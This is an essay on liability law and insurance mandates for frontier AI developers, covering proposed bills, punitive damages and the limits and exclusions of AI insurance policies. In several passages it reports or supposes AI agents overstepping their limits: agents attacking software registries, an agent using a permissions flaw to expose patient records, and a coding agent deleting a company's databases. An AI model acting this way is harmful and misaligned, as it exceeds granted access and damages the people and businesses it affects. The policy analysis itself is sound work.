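Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented. By that test, a developer would be careless to skip the $30 million containment measure in the earlier example, because it prevents $40 million of expected loss a year. A developer that buys the measure has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing if the $1 billion accident, which still has a 1 per cent chance of happening, occurs. Courts also look at what other companies do, but that is a weak guide when there are only about five frontier developers and all of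 them are hurrying.

Under strict liability the developer pays for the accident whether or not it bought the safety measure. It still buys the measure, but it also bears the remaining $10 million a year of expected loss. That can change whether it releases the model. Suppose the model would earn $36 million a year before safety spending. Under negligence the developer buys the measure, releases the model and keeps $6 million, while outsiders bear $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $4 million a year, so it holds the model back.

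Strict liability also gives developers a reason to do safety research. Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether the developer used the precautions that existed, so a company can release a model that nobody knows how to control and still argue that it did everything a careful company could. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm either way, so it gains by inventing better precautions.

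The main objection is that strict liability will suppress useful products. One reply, in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, is that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause and the risks they generate, and that activities that impose such costs on others tend to be overproduced. This reply is sound if developers also collect most of the benefit. But if customers gained $20 million a year more from the model than they paid for it, strict liability would still keep it off the market, even though releasing it would leave society $16 million better off.

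### Proving the cause inside a closed company

In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The researchers' evidence included package names containing "oai" and code that looked machine-written, and OpenAI said it was investigating. A court would want stronger evidence from logs that the developer holds.

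A victim can ask a court to order the developer to hand over documents, but usually only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive an early request to dismiss it. To prove negligence, the victim then has to identify a particular careless decision in the company's training, testing or monitoring. The Future of Life Institute considers this an impossible burden, which is its main reason for preferring strict liability. Foreseeability is another difficulty because, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), agents make their own decisions across diverse and unpredictable contexts. A developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a particular attack, and a victim could answer that releasing something so unpredictable was itself careless.

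Under strict liability, victims need not prove that the developer was careless, but they must still show that the model caused the harm. This is hardest to show when a person misuses the model. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 4 per cent chance of building a working biological weapon without a model, and that a model's advice raises this to 6 per cent. If an attack happens, the chance that the group needed the model is one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that the model more likely than not caused the harm, so the victims lose, and the developer never pays for making such attacks 50 per cent more likely. If the model had tripled the chance from 2 to 6 per cent, the victims would win every time, including the third of cases in which the group would have succeeded anyway.

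Legislators can make proof easier without abolishing the need for it. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it would let a victim rely on circumstantial evidence when the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software from December 2026, goes further by letting a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If courts could similarly presume causation when a developer failed to keep its agents' logs, developers would no longer benefit from keeping poor records.

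### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so under strict liability its expected payment is $50 million a year. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the developer's expected payment by only $25 million, so the developer does not buy it.

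Negligence works a little better in this case. A court that knew about the measure would call it careless to leave it out, and a developer that bought it would owe nothing. Buying it would therefore save the developer the whole $50 million expected payment instead of half. The developer would need at least $200 billion in assets for the measure to be worth buying under negligence, compared with $400 billion under strict liability. This advantage disappears if the victims cannot prove that the developer left the measure out.

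An article in Lawfare distinguishes two failures, underdeterrence and undercompensation. In its example, the developer ignores most of the danger, and victims would recover at most five cents per dollar lost. A public fund could compensate the victims in full without giving the developer any reason to be more careful.

### Bills that would make developers pay

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It classes developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long classed blasting. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer could not defend itself by arguing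 that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

The bill adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, whereas California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. Two hundred break-ins costing $10 million each might qualify under the bill, if a court accepted the losses as damage to property. But victims of an accident would have to sue under ordinary law and prove negligence or a defect if it killed 99 people, and would not have to if it killed 100.

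Under the bill, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them, and that developer could then recover a share from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. That clause needs redrafting because it applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines. The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay. Since its strict liability begins at roughly $1 billion, it would work best for losses between that figure and the value of the developer's assets.

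The ARCH Act would also cancel contracts that make other companies reimburse a frontier developer for its liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot stop a stranger from suing the developer, because the stranger never agreed to them. But if a contract requires the customer to reimburse the developer, the cost and the reason to insure against it move to a company that cannot retrain the model.

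Product liability lies between negligence and the ARCH Act. The victim has to prove that the product was defective. For a design defect, that usually means showing that a safer alternative was feasible. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says courts are unsure whether AI models are products at all. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, without finding the developer liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would settle by statute whether AI models are products.

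The AI LEAD Act would also settle this question. A business that merely uses an AI system could ask to be dismissed from the lawsuit, but only if the developer was available and solvent, so a victim might still be able to pursue the business if the developer was bankrupt. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 is harsher on developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a victim would not have to identify a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

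Two proposals followed the summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents. On 7 October Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so a similar case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy wants negligent executives to face prison, a penalty that would still apply if the company went bankrupt and could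 not pay damages.

| Proposal | Status | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | Its model causes catastrophic harm, with or without fault |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty |
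| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Aims to make suits by third parties easier |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, October 2026 | It fails to take reasonable safeguards against hacking it had reason to expect |

The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says violations of the SAFE AI Act would carry civil penalties. A civil penalty normally punishes a broken rule and goes to the government. If a developer followed every rule and its model still did something nobody intended, a penalty would apply only if the rules made the model's action itself a violation. Victims would still need a right to sue.

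Federal law could also override state liability laws. FRONTIER's exception for general state laws presumably covers negligence law, but a strict-liability statute written only for frontier developers would be harder to describe as general.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Weil has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe occurs. If a failure caused a small harm but could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

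In the trillion-dollar example, the developer would never pay for $950 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly harm. Suppose the same weakness also causes two small accidents a year, costing $20 million each, and the $200 million safety measure would halve those as well. If courts add $475 million in punitive damages to the award for each small accident, they recover the missing $950 million in an average year. The measure now saves the developer $475 million in punitive damages, $20 million in ordinary damages and $25 million of its expected payment for the catastrophe. The total of $520 million equals what the measure saves society and exceeds the measure's $200 million cost, so the developer buys it.

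The result depends on how closely the small accidents are related to the large one. A filter that halved the small accidents but did not reduce the risk of catastrophe would save the developer $495 million, though it would be worth only $20 million to society. Weil would therefore award more when preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. But a court would have to estimate both that connection and the chance of a catastrophe, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award roughly ten times too large.

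American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An award of $475 million on top of $20 million in compensation is almost 24 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, which would help Weil's argument. Some states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself, and its premium would not reflect them.

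Large punitive awards would also discourage incident reporting. A developer that might owe an extra $475 million after a minor accident has a much stronger reason to hide it. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would need heavier penalties for concealment, or a discount for companies that reported promptly.

### Protecting certified developers from lawsuits

Dean Ball's 2025 plan, by contrast, would protect some developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. To qualify, developers would volunteer to be certified by private bodies authorised by government. Ball worries that lawsuits would leave AI policy to judges and juries, who would decide case by case, long after the event, what a developer should have done. Under his plan, a developer could follow a published standard and know in advance what was required of it, and it wouldn't have to pay for a crime that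 somebody else chose to commit.

Legislators have proposed similar exchanges with weaker conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from liability if they disclosed information about how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes. The bill would protect developers from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. SB 3444 would therefore excuse ordinary carelessness at about the level of harm where the ARCH Act would make developers liable whether or not they were careless.

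The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is the backstop for a developer's other duties. A liability shield for certified developers removes their reason to do more than the certificate requires, even when they know of a danger that the certifier has missed. It also leaves victims to bear the loss and insurers with no liability to charge for. Weil's objection to developers hiring their own certifiers becomes more serious if a certifier's approval takes away other people's right to sue.

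For the largest losses, however, a shield might give up little deterrence. In the trillion-dollar example, liability gives the developer an incentive worth only $25 million or $50 million to buy the $200 million measure. If a certifier required the measure, society would avoid $500 million a year in expected harm, even though nobody could sue. That trade is reasonable if the standard is demanding and the certifier enforces it, but SB 3444 mainly requires published reports. For a $65 million hospital break-in, which the developer could easily pay for, the shield would remove a deterrent that works. A more cautious law would treat certification as evidence of reasonable care and let victims rebut it. Ball's protection, at least, covers misuse by customers, so it might not protect a developer whose agent attacked a target that nobody had chosen.

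### Harm that no liability rule reaches

Some harm never leads to a successful lawsuit, even when the developer is solvent. American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses to people who had no prior relationship with the defendant, so if an AI agent disabled a port, the factories that ran out of parts might recover nothing. When millions of people each lose a small amount, suing may cost more than they would recover. Victims abroad may have trouble suing in the developer's country, and an attacker who used an openly available model may leave no evidence of which model it was.

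A large enough catastrophe could also destroy the courts, the developer and the people who would have sued. A measure that cut the yearly chance of human extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would save the developer nothing in damages under negligence or strict liability, because nobody would be left to collect them. The developer's staff and owners have their own reasons to fear extinction, but a company that expects its rivals to keep developing AI regardless may do so too. The law can change that decision only before the catastrophe, either by making the developer pay in smaller cases, as Weil suggests, or by making the measure a condition of a licence.

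## Writing an insurance requirement, and the cover insurers sell

A right to sue is worth little if the developer cannot pay the damages, and liability law lets each developer decide whether to insure. Massachusetts made car insurance mandatory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, on the model of nuclear power.

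The oldest argument for compulsory insurance is that victims get paid. If a young AI company with $20 million in assets causes $65 million of damage to a hospital, the hospital recovers less than a third of its loss. If the company also had a $50 million policy, the hospital could recover everything.

An insurer also has to examine the developer before selling to it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Even a policy much smaller than the possible loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will take some of it. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI expresses doubt that insurers can model the largest AI risks accurately or get clients to take meaningful precautions. That is a good reason not to rely on the insurer's assessment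 alone, though an insurer with $50 million at stake has some reason to assess the risk properly.

Mandatory insurance also removes the advantage of being uninsured. The premium hardly matters to a company that earns billions, but the insurer's conditions might. Suppose an insurer requires six weeks of testing before it covers a new model. A developer that agreed while its rivals went uninsured would lose six weeks of sales in the few months when a new model earns most. If every developer must be insured, they all face a similar wait, provided insurers don't compete for business by requiring less testing.

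### Who must buy, and for which harms

California's revenue threshold of $500 million would be a poor test of who must insure. A developer with billions in revenue can pay a $65 million award itself, but the threshold would exempt developers with too little revenue to do so, whose victims most need the insurance. It would make more sense to require insurance of every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The law should also require the parent company to arrange the policy, because otherwise a large group could put its models in a subsidiary with few assets. Cover should start with training or internal use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model.

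Legislators could also require business customers to insure. These customers already carry much of the risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had paid $200,000 and lost $5 million would therefore bear $4.8 million of the loss. But if the purpose is to make models safer, the developer should have to insure, because it can retrain them.

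The law then has to say which losses the policy must cover, since some AI insurance pays nothing to third parties. Munich Re's aiSure, for example, pays the client when a model performs worse than the insurer and client agreed it would, but it doesn't compensate a stranger whose network an AI agent has broken into. A mandate should name injury, property damage, exposed data and the cost of repairing a breached system, and it should require payment whether or not a human attacker was involved.

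Copyright is a harder case. Authors are third parties too, and their claims can be large. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in one settlement, partly from its own funds. That is 30 times a $50 million limit. If one policy covered both copyright and accidents, the authors' claims could use up the limit before an injured person got to court. A separate limit for accidents and intrusions would prevent this.

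Timing can also leave victims without cover. Testudo, a British AI insurer, sells policies that cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Suppose an AI agent steals a hospital's records in November, the developer's policy ends in December, and the hospital discovers the theft in March. If the developer has gone out of business and not renewed, nobody pays the claim. The law could require insurers to accept claims for several years after a policy ends.

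### The minimum limit

In late 2026 the most a specialist AI policy would pay was $25 million from Armilla, or $50 million from either the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) or Munich Re. OpenAI had reportedly arranged as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor notes that accounts of the figure differed. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover existed.

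Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance and may gain from talk of a shortage, but Anthropic, one of the largest potential buyers, describes the market similarly. It filed the registration statement for its share offering on 26 October, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to an article in the National Law Review, Anthropic also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies routinely list many risks in these filings, so the warning doesn't measure the shortage. Anthropic's revenue gives a better sense of scale, since the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $50 million about every 13 hours.

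A limit that small barely changes a large developer's incentives. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a $200 million safety measure that halved the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance saved a developer with $50 billion in assets only $25 million. If the developer also had a $50 million policy, the measure would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $25,000 a year. Even if the insurer noticed the measure and lowered the premium by that full amount, the developer would save only $25,025,000 and still wouldn't buy the measure. To change its decision, its assets and insurance together would have to reach $400 billion, which would require a policy limit of $350 billion, or 7,000 times what Munich Re offers.

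A small policy may even weaken the developer's incentive to prevent losses it could pay itself. Without insurance, the developer would bear the whole $65 million cost of the hospital break-in. With a $5 million deductible and a $50 million limit, it bears $15 million. Its incentive stays as strong as it was without insurance only if its premium reflects how careful it is.

For the company with $20 million, by contrast, a $50 million policy raises the money available to victims from $20 million to $70 million, and a well-set premium would make the company take into account losses that it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. So a limit that insurers can supply today is most useful for small developers and the people they harm. Requiring the same limit of a company like Anthropic would mainly produce an outside assessment.

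### Why thousands of small claims are worse than one large one

Insurers can afford individual losses much larger than $50 million. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He says they cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

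Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year that the model fails everywhere. The average payout is still $100 million a year, but in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in the year of the failure it owes $10 billion. Premiums set to cover the average payout would take decades to add up to that much, and the failure could happen in the first year.

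The market is close to the second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80 per cent. CSIS sees this concentration as a limit to Bengio's comparison with nuclear power, because a reactor accident happens in one place.

A developer's own policy has a single limit, so it looks safer for the insurer than this. If 10,000 businesses sue a developer with a $400 million policy, the insurer pays at most $400 million under that policy. But the same failure would also produce claims under those businesses' own policies. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer that could afford the developer's policy by itself may not want to add it to the others.

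Actual losses from AI have been modest so far. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a November report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which estimated that the AI cases it had seen could cost the industry around $100 million. AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in Allianz's claims data, though Allianz warns that insurers record many AI losses under other headings. Even so, insurers seem cautious mostly because of what one failure might cost them, rather than what they have already paid.

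### Permitted exclusions

A developer could hold a policy with a high limit that never pays because it excludes harm caused by AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, CG 40 47, a general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to claims over products and finished work. In July the ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

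Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings, of which 2,369 were in force by the end of July. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* presents all 2,369 as general liability exclusions, but the review also covered umbrella, professional and other policies. The count shows how quickly insurers prepared to withdraw cover, but it doesn't measure how many businesses have lost it. Insurance Journal (2026) describes insurers filing the forms so that they are able to use them, and AIG has said it has no plans to use its exclusion.

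Some insurers have gone further than the ISO. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claim can be excluded merely because someone alleges that AI was used. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a similar clause that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. An accountant with such a clause would still be covered for ordinary mistakes, but a frontier developer would have almost no cover, because almost everything it does involves AI. The developer's policy might still satisfy a law that specified only a coverage limit.

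Policies written for AI have gaps as well. Bloomberg Law says that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the client cannot explain. Excluding black-box systems would defeat the purpose of a mandate, since nobody can fully explain a frontier model. Covering only listed models could be useful if the law required the developer to have each new model listed before using it, because the insurer would then have to reassess the risk each time. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as they could when the insurer assessed them at the start.

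Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a client's model provider, because the industry cannot yet insure them. That exclusion is sensible in a shop's policy, but in the provider's own policy it would remove cover for the main danger. A mandate therefore needs to permit only a short list of exclusions, such as war. It should also make the insurer pay victims even if the developer has broken the policy's terms, and let the insurer recover the money from the developer afterwards.

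### One data leak under three policies

Suppose a billing company gives an AI agent a valid login to one clinic's records. While reconciling accounts, the agent finds a flaw in the permissions, uses it to open other clinics' records, and leaves 200,000 patients' details on a public page. No outsider has broken in. The company spends $2 million on investigating the leak and notifying patients, and owes the patients $4 million. It has three insurance policies, with limits invented for this example. One is a dedicated AI policy with a $250,000 deductible.

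| Policy | Limit | What must happen for it to pay | The difficulty | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, with CG 40 47 | $5 million | Injury, property damage, or a covered privacy claim | The claim arises out of generative AI | Nothing |
| Cyber | $5 million | Usually, unauthorised access to a system | The agent had a valid login | Nothing, $500,000 or up to $5 million |
| Dedicated AI | $10 million | An agent exceeds its authority or exposes data | The policy may not list this model | Up to $5.75 million |

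Without CG 40 47, the general liability insurer might have paid some of the patients' privacy claims. It would not have paid for the company's own investigation, because the policy covers harm to others.

Whether the cyber policy would pay is the hardest to predict. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that used valid credentials to delete the databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not cover a loss like that. The billing company has a better argument, since its agent used a flaw to go beyond what its login allowed. The insurer could reply that the agent was the company's own tool, and the outcome might depend on whether the policy's definition of a "user" includes software. Even if the company wins, a policy with a $5 million limit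 may cap AI losses at $500,000.

Insurers are starting to sell dedicated policies for this kind of loss. Cowbell will offer one to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy covers AI agents that exceed their authority or expose data.

The patients might also sue the developer of the model. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the policyholder. Showing that an agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough unless the policyholder also failed to take reasonable steps. If a state adopted strict liability, a developer could therefore owe damages that its policy did not cover because the developer was not at fault. Many policies also exclude intentional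 acts, and an insurer might argue that the agent's attack was intentional. A mandate should require cover for whatever liability the law imposes and provide that an agent's choices do not count as the developer's intentions.

### The deductible, and what counts as one event

A $5 million deductible is trivial to a company with $50 billion. A percentage would work better, since a developer that had to pay a tenth of every covered loss would bear $30 million of a $300 million loss. If a small developer could not pay its deductible, the victims would bear that part of the loss. The insurer should therefore pay victims in full, up to the policy limit, and then collect the deductible from the developer.

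The effect of the deductible also depends on how the policy counts events. Stewarts points out that thousands of actions by agents could count as one event, several attacks, or a series with a single cause. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $5 million and a limit of $50 million for each event, with no annual cap, and that agents break into 200 companies, causing each to lose $2 million. If this is one event, the insurer pays $50 million of the $400 million total. If it is 200 events, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. But if each company loses $10 million, the insurer pays $50 million for one event and $1 billion for 200. Once the losses were known, each side would argue for the count that favored it. The law should fix the rule in advance, for example by treating all losses from the same fault in the same model as one event.

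### Whether self-insurance counts

Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary they fund for the purpose. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks. In October 2025 OpenAI was also considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on roughly $60 billion from its investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

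A captive can be valuable to victims, although CSIS dismisses it as a partition in the company's balance sheet. A captive with $1 billion in cash, legally reserved for victims, would pay 20 times as much as Munich Re's largest policy. It would also stop the developer from spending that money or paying it to shareholders before a court had ruled. The captive must not hold the developer's own shares, which could become worthless after the accident it was meant to cover. CSIS is right that a captive adds nothing to the insurance market, and a developer that insures itself also has to assess its own risk.

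A reasonable compromise would require each developer to buy the first $50 million of cover from an outside insurer, which would have to assess the developer, and let a captive (an insurer the developer owns) provide the rest. A rich developer could meet a $1 billion requirement this way, but a small one probably could not, so the rule would favour incumbents.

### When no insurer will sell

If the law does not accept captive insurers, a high required limit amounts to a ban. At $50 million, a careful developer could probably find a policy. At $300 million, perhaps only OpenAI could comply, and at $1 billion, California's threshold for catastrophic property damage, probably no developer could, however careful it was. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. A mandate would make that prohibition a legal one, because a developer that could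 not get insurance could not be licensed.

Some people would welcome the ban as the country finally heeding a warning, since insurers take on risk for a living and will not take on this one. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a related argument, that the law lets shareholders lose no more than they invested because it assumes somebody insures, regulates or otherwise compensates for the harm a company does. If nobody does, shareholders keep the profits while the public carries the largest losses. The article therefore calls for Congress to create licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops before AI developers sell shares to the public.

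CSIS instead sees a market failure that could stop useful work. In a survey it cites, more than 90 per cent of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Insurers hold back partly because they cannot see how clients use AI or check that clients' safeguards exist. As a result, they refuse careful companies that cannot prove they are careful, along with careless ones.

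When insurers refuse to cover a whole industry, the refusal is weak evidence about whether a particular model is worth its risk. Suppose a model brings society $20 billion of benefit a year and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year and the model is worth having. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $50 billion a year and it is not. Insurers would refuse full cover in both cases because none could pay $1 trillion. If they covered four developers and turned down a fifth, that would be a real warning about the fifth. In late 2026 the shortage of cover applied to the whole industry, which fits the market-failure reading better. That does not show that the models are safe enough to release, and the people who would bear the uninsured loss have not agreed to bear it.

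The law should therefore say what happens when insurers refuse cover. A developer could give the licensing authority written refusals from several insurers, with their reasons. If the insurers objected to the developer's security, the authority could withhold permission until the developer fixed it. If the insurers lacked capital, the authority could accept a captive insurer, public cover, or a mutual insurer owned by the developers, which *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes. Officials, unlike underwriters, would then have to defend any ban in public.

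A legislature could also start with a limit that insurers can supply and raise it on a fixed schedule. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for companies that would sell this cover, believe that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The schedule should not just follow what the market offers, because insurers could then keep the requirement low by selling little cover.

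## Testing whether premiums price AI risk or only spread it

If a developer installs a safeguard that reduces expected harm to other people by $25 million a year, and its insurer then lowers the annual premium by about $25 million, the premium prices the risk. If the premium stays the same, the insurance only spreads the cost of accidents. Dividing the fall in the premium by the reduction in expected harm gives a score, where 1 means full pricing and 0 means pure spreading.

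To show that insurance prices risk, a safeguard has to lower the premium of the developer that adopts it. Suppose one developer's safeguard saves its insurer $25 million, and the insurer responds by charging each of the five developers it covers $5 million less. The developer that bought the safeguard gets back only a fifth of the saving. The fall in its premium also has to be compared with the reduction in harm, not the reduction in liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information. A premium that fell for such a reason would reward the developer even though nobody was safer.

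### One year of losses under a $1 billion policy

An insurer builds a premium from the claims it expects to pay in an average year, its expenses, and a charge for uncertainty and for the capital it must hold. Of these, expected claims are the part that should fall when a developer becomes safer.

Suppose a developer could cause any of three accidents in a year, and courts would hold it liable for all the damage. Its insurance policy has a $1 billion limit and no deductible. All the figures in this example are invented.

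| Accident | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Expected insured loss | Harm removed by halving the chance | Fall in expected insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million | $500 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $1.15 billion | $61 million | | |

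The insurer expects to pay about 5 per cent of the expected harm. The trillion-dollar catastrophe accounts for 87 per cent of that harm but less than 2 per cent of the insurer's expected payout. A developer that halves the chance of the smallest accident could score 1, because the insurer saves as much as society does. Halving the chance of the catastrophe scores 0.001. Limiting its damage to $100 billion through better containment would score 0, because expected harm would fall by $900 million a year but the insurer would still owe its full $1 billion if the catastrophe happened.

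The rest of the premium hardly changes this. Suppose the insurer holds $600 million of capital against the policy, its investors want 5 per cent a year for risking it, and its expenses are $9 million. The premium is then $61 million plus $30 million plus $9 million, or $100 million. Insurers often plan for the loss that has a 1-in-250 chance of being exceeded in a year. This policy has about a 1.1 per cent chance of costing the full $1 billion, and halving the chance of the catastrophe lowers that to 1.05 per cent. Both figures are well above 1 in 250, so the insurer would still plan for a $1 billion loss and hold the same capital. If it instead marked up the expected loss by a fixed percentage, as the pricing formula of Trout and colleagues does, halving the chance of the catastrophe would lower the premium by about $0.8 million rather than $0.5 million.

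A larger policy would help less than one might expect. With a $10 billion limit, the insurer would expect to pay $160 million a year, or 14 per cent of the harm. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would score 0.01. A developer with $50 billion in assets would also save about $25 million a year in damages above the $1 billion limit, but liability law would create that incentive even without insurance.

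These scores are the best an insurer could achieve if it knew every probability exactly.

### What an insurer would need to know

Insurers usually learn from past losses, but a single frontier developer has too few of them. Even the most frequent accident in the example happens once in ten years on average. If the developer halves that chance, the probability of five years without such an accident rises only from 59 to 77 per cent. An insurer that initially thought the improvement as likely as not would think it 57 per cent likely after five years without such an accident, which is weak grounds for halving the premium.

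Thousands of businesses use AI, so insurers can learn about them much faster, but the records are still poor. Trout and colleagues note that a failing AI agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong results, that companies settle many lawsuits privately, and that public incident databases rarely give costs in dollars.

For rare disasters, insurers use causal models in place of historical data. A hurricane model generates thousands of possible storms, estimates the wind at each insured building and converts it into repair costs. A comparable model of AI risk would have to trace how a flaw in one company's system affects everything that depends on that system, and then estimate the damage. In 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's to begin developing formal AI scenarios. They thought no more than 50 people worldwide were working full-time on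 failures that emerge when many agents interact.

Low limits also give insurers little reason to pay for such a model. If the trillion-dollar catastrophe were ten times as likely as the insurer believed, expected harm would be $9 billion a year higher, but the insurer's expected payout would rise by only $9 million a year, from $61 million to $70 million. That increase is the same size as the insurer's annual expenses.

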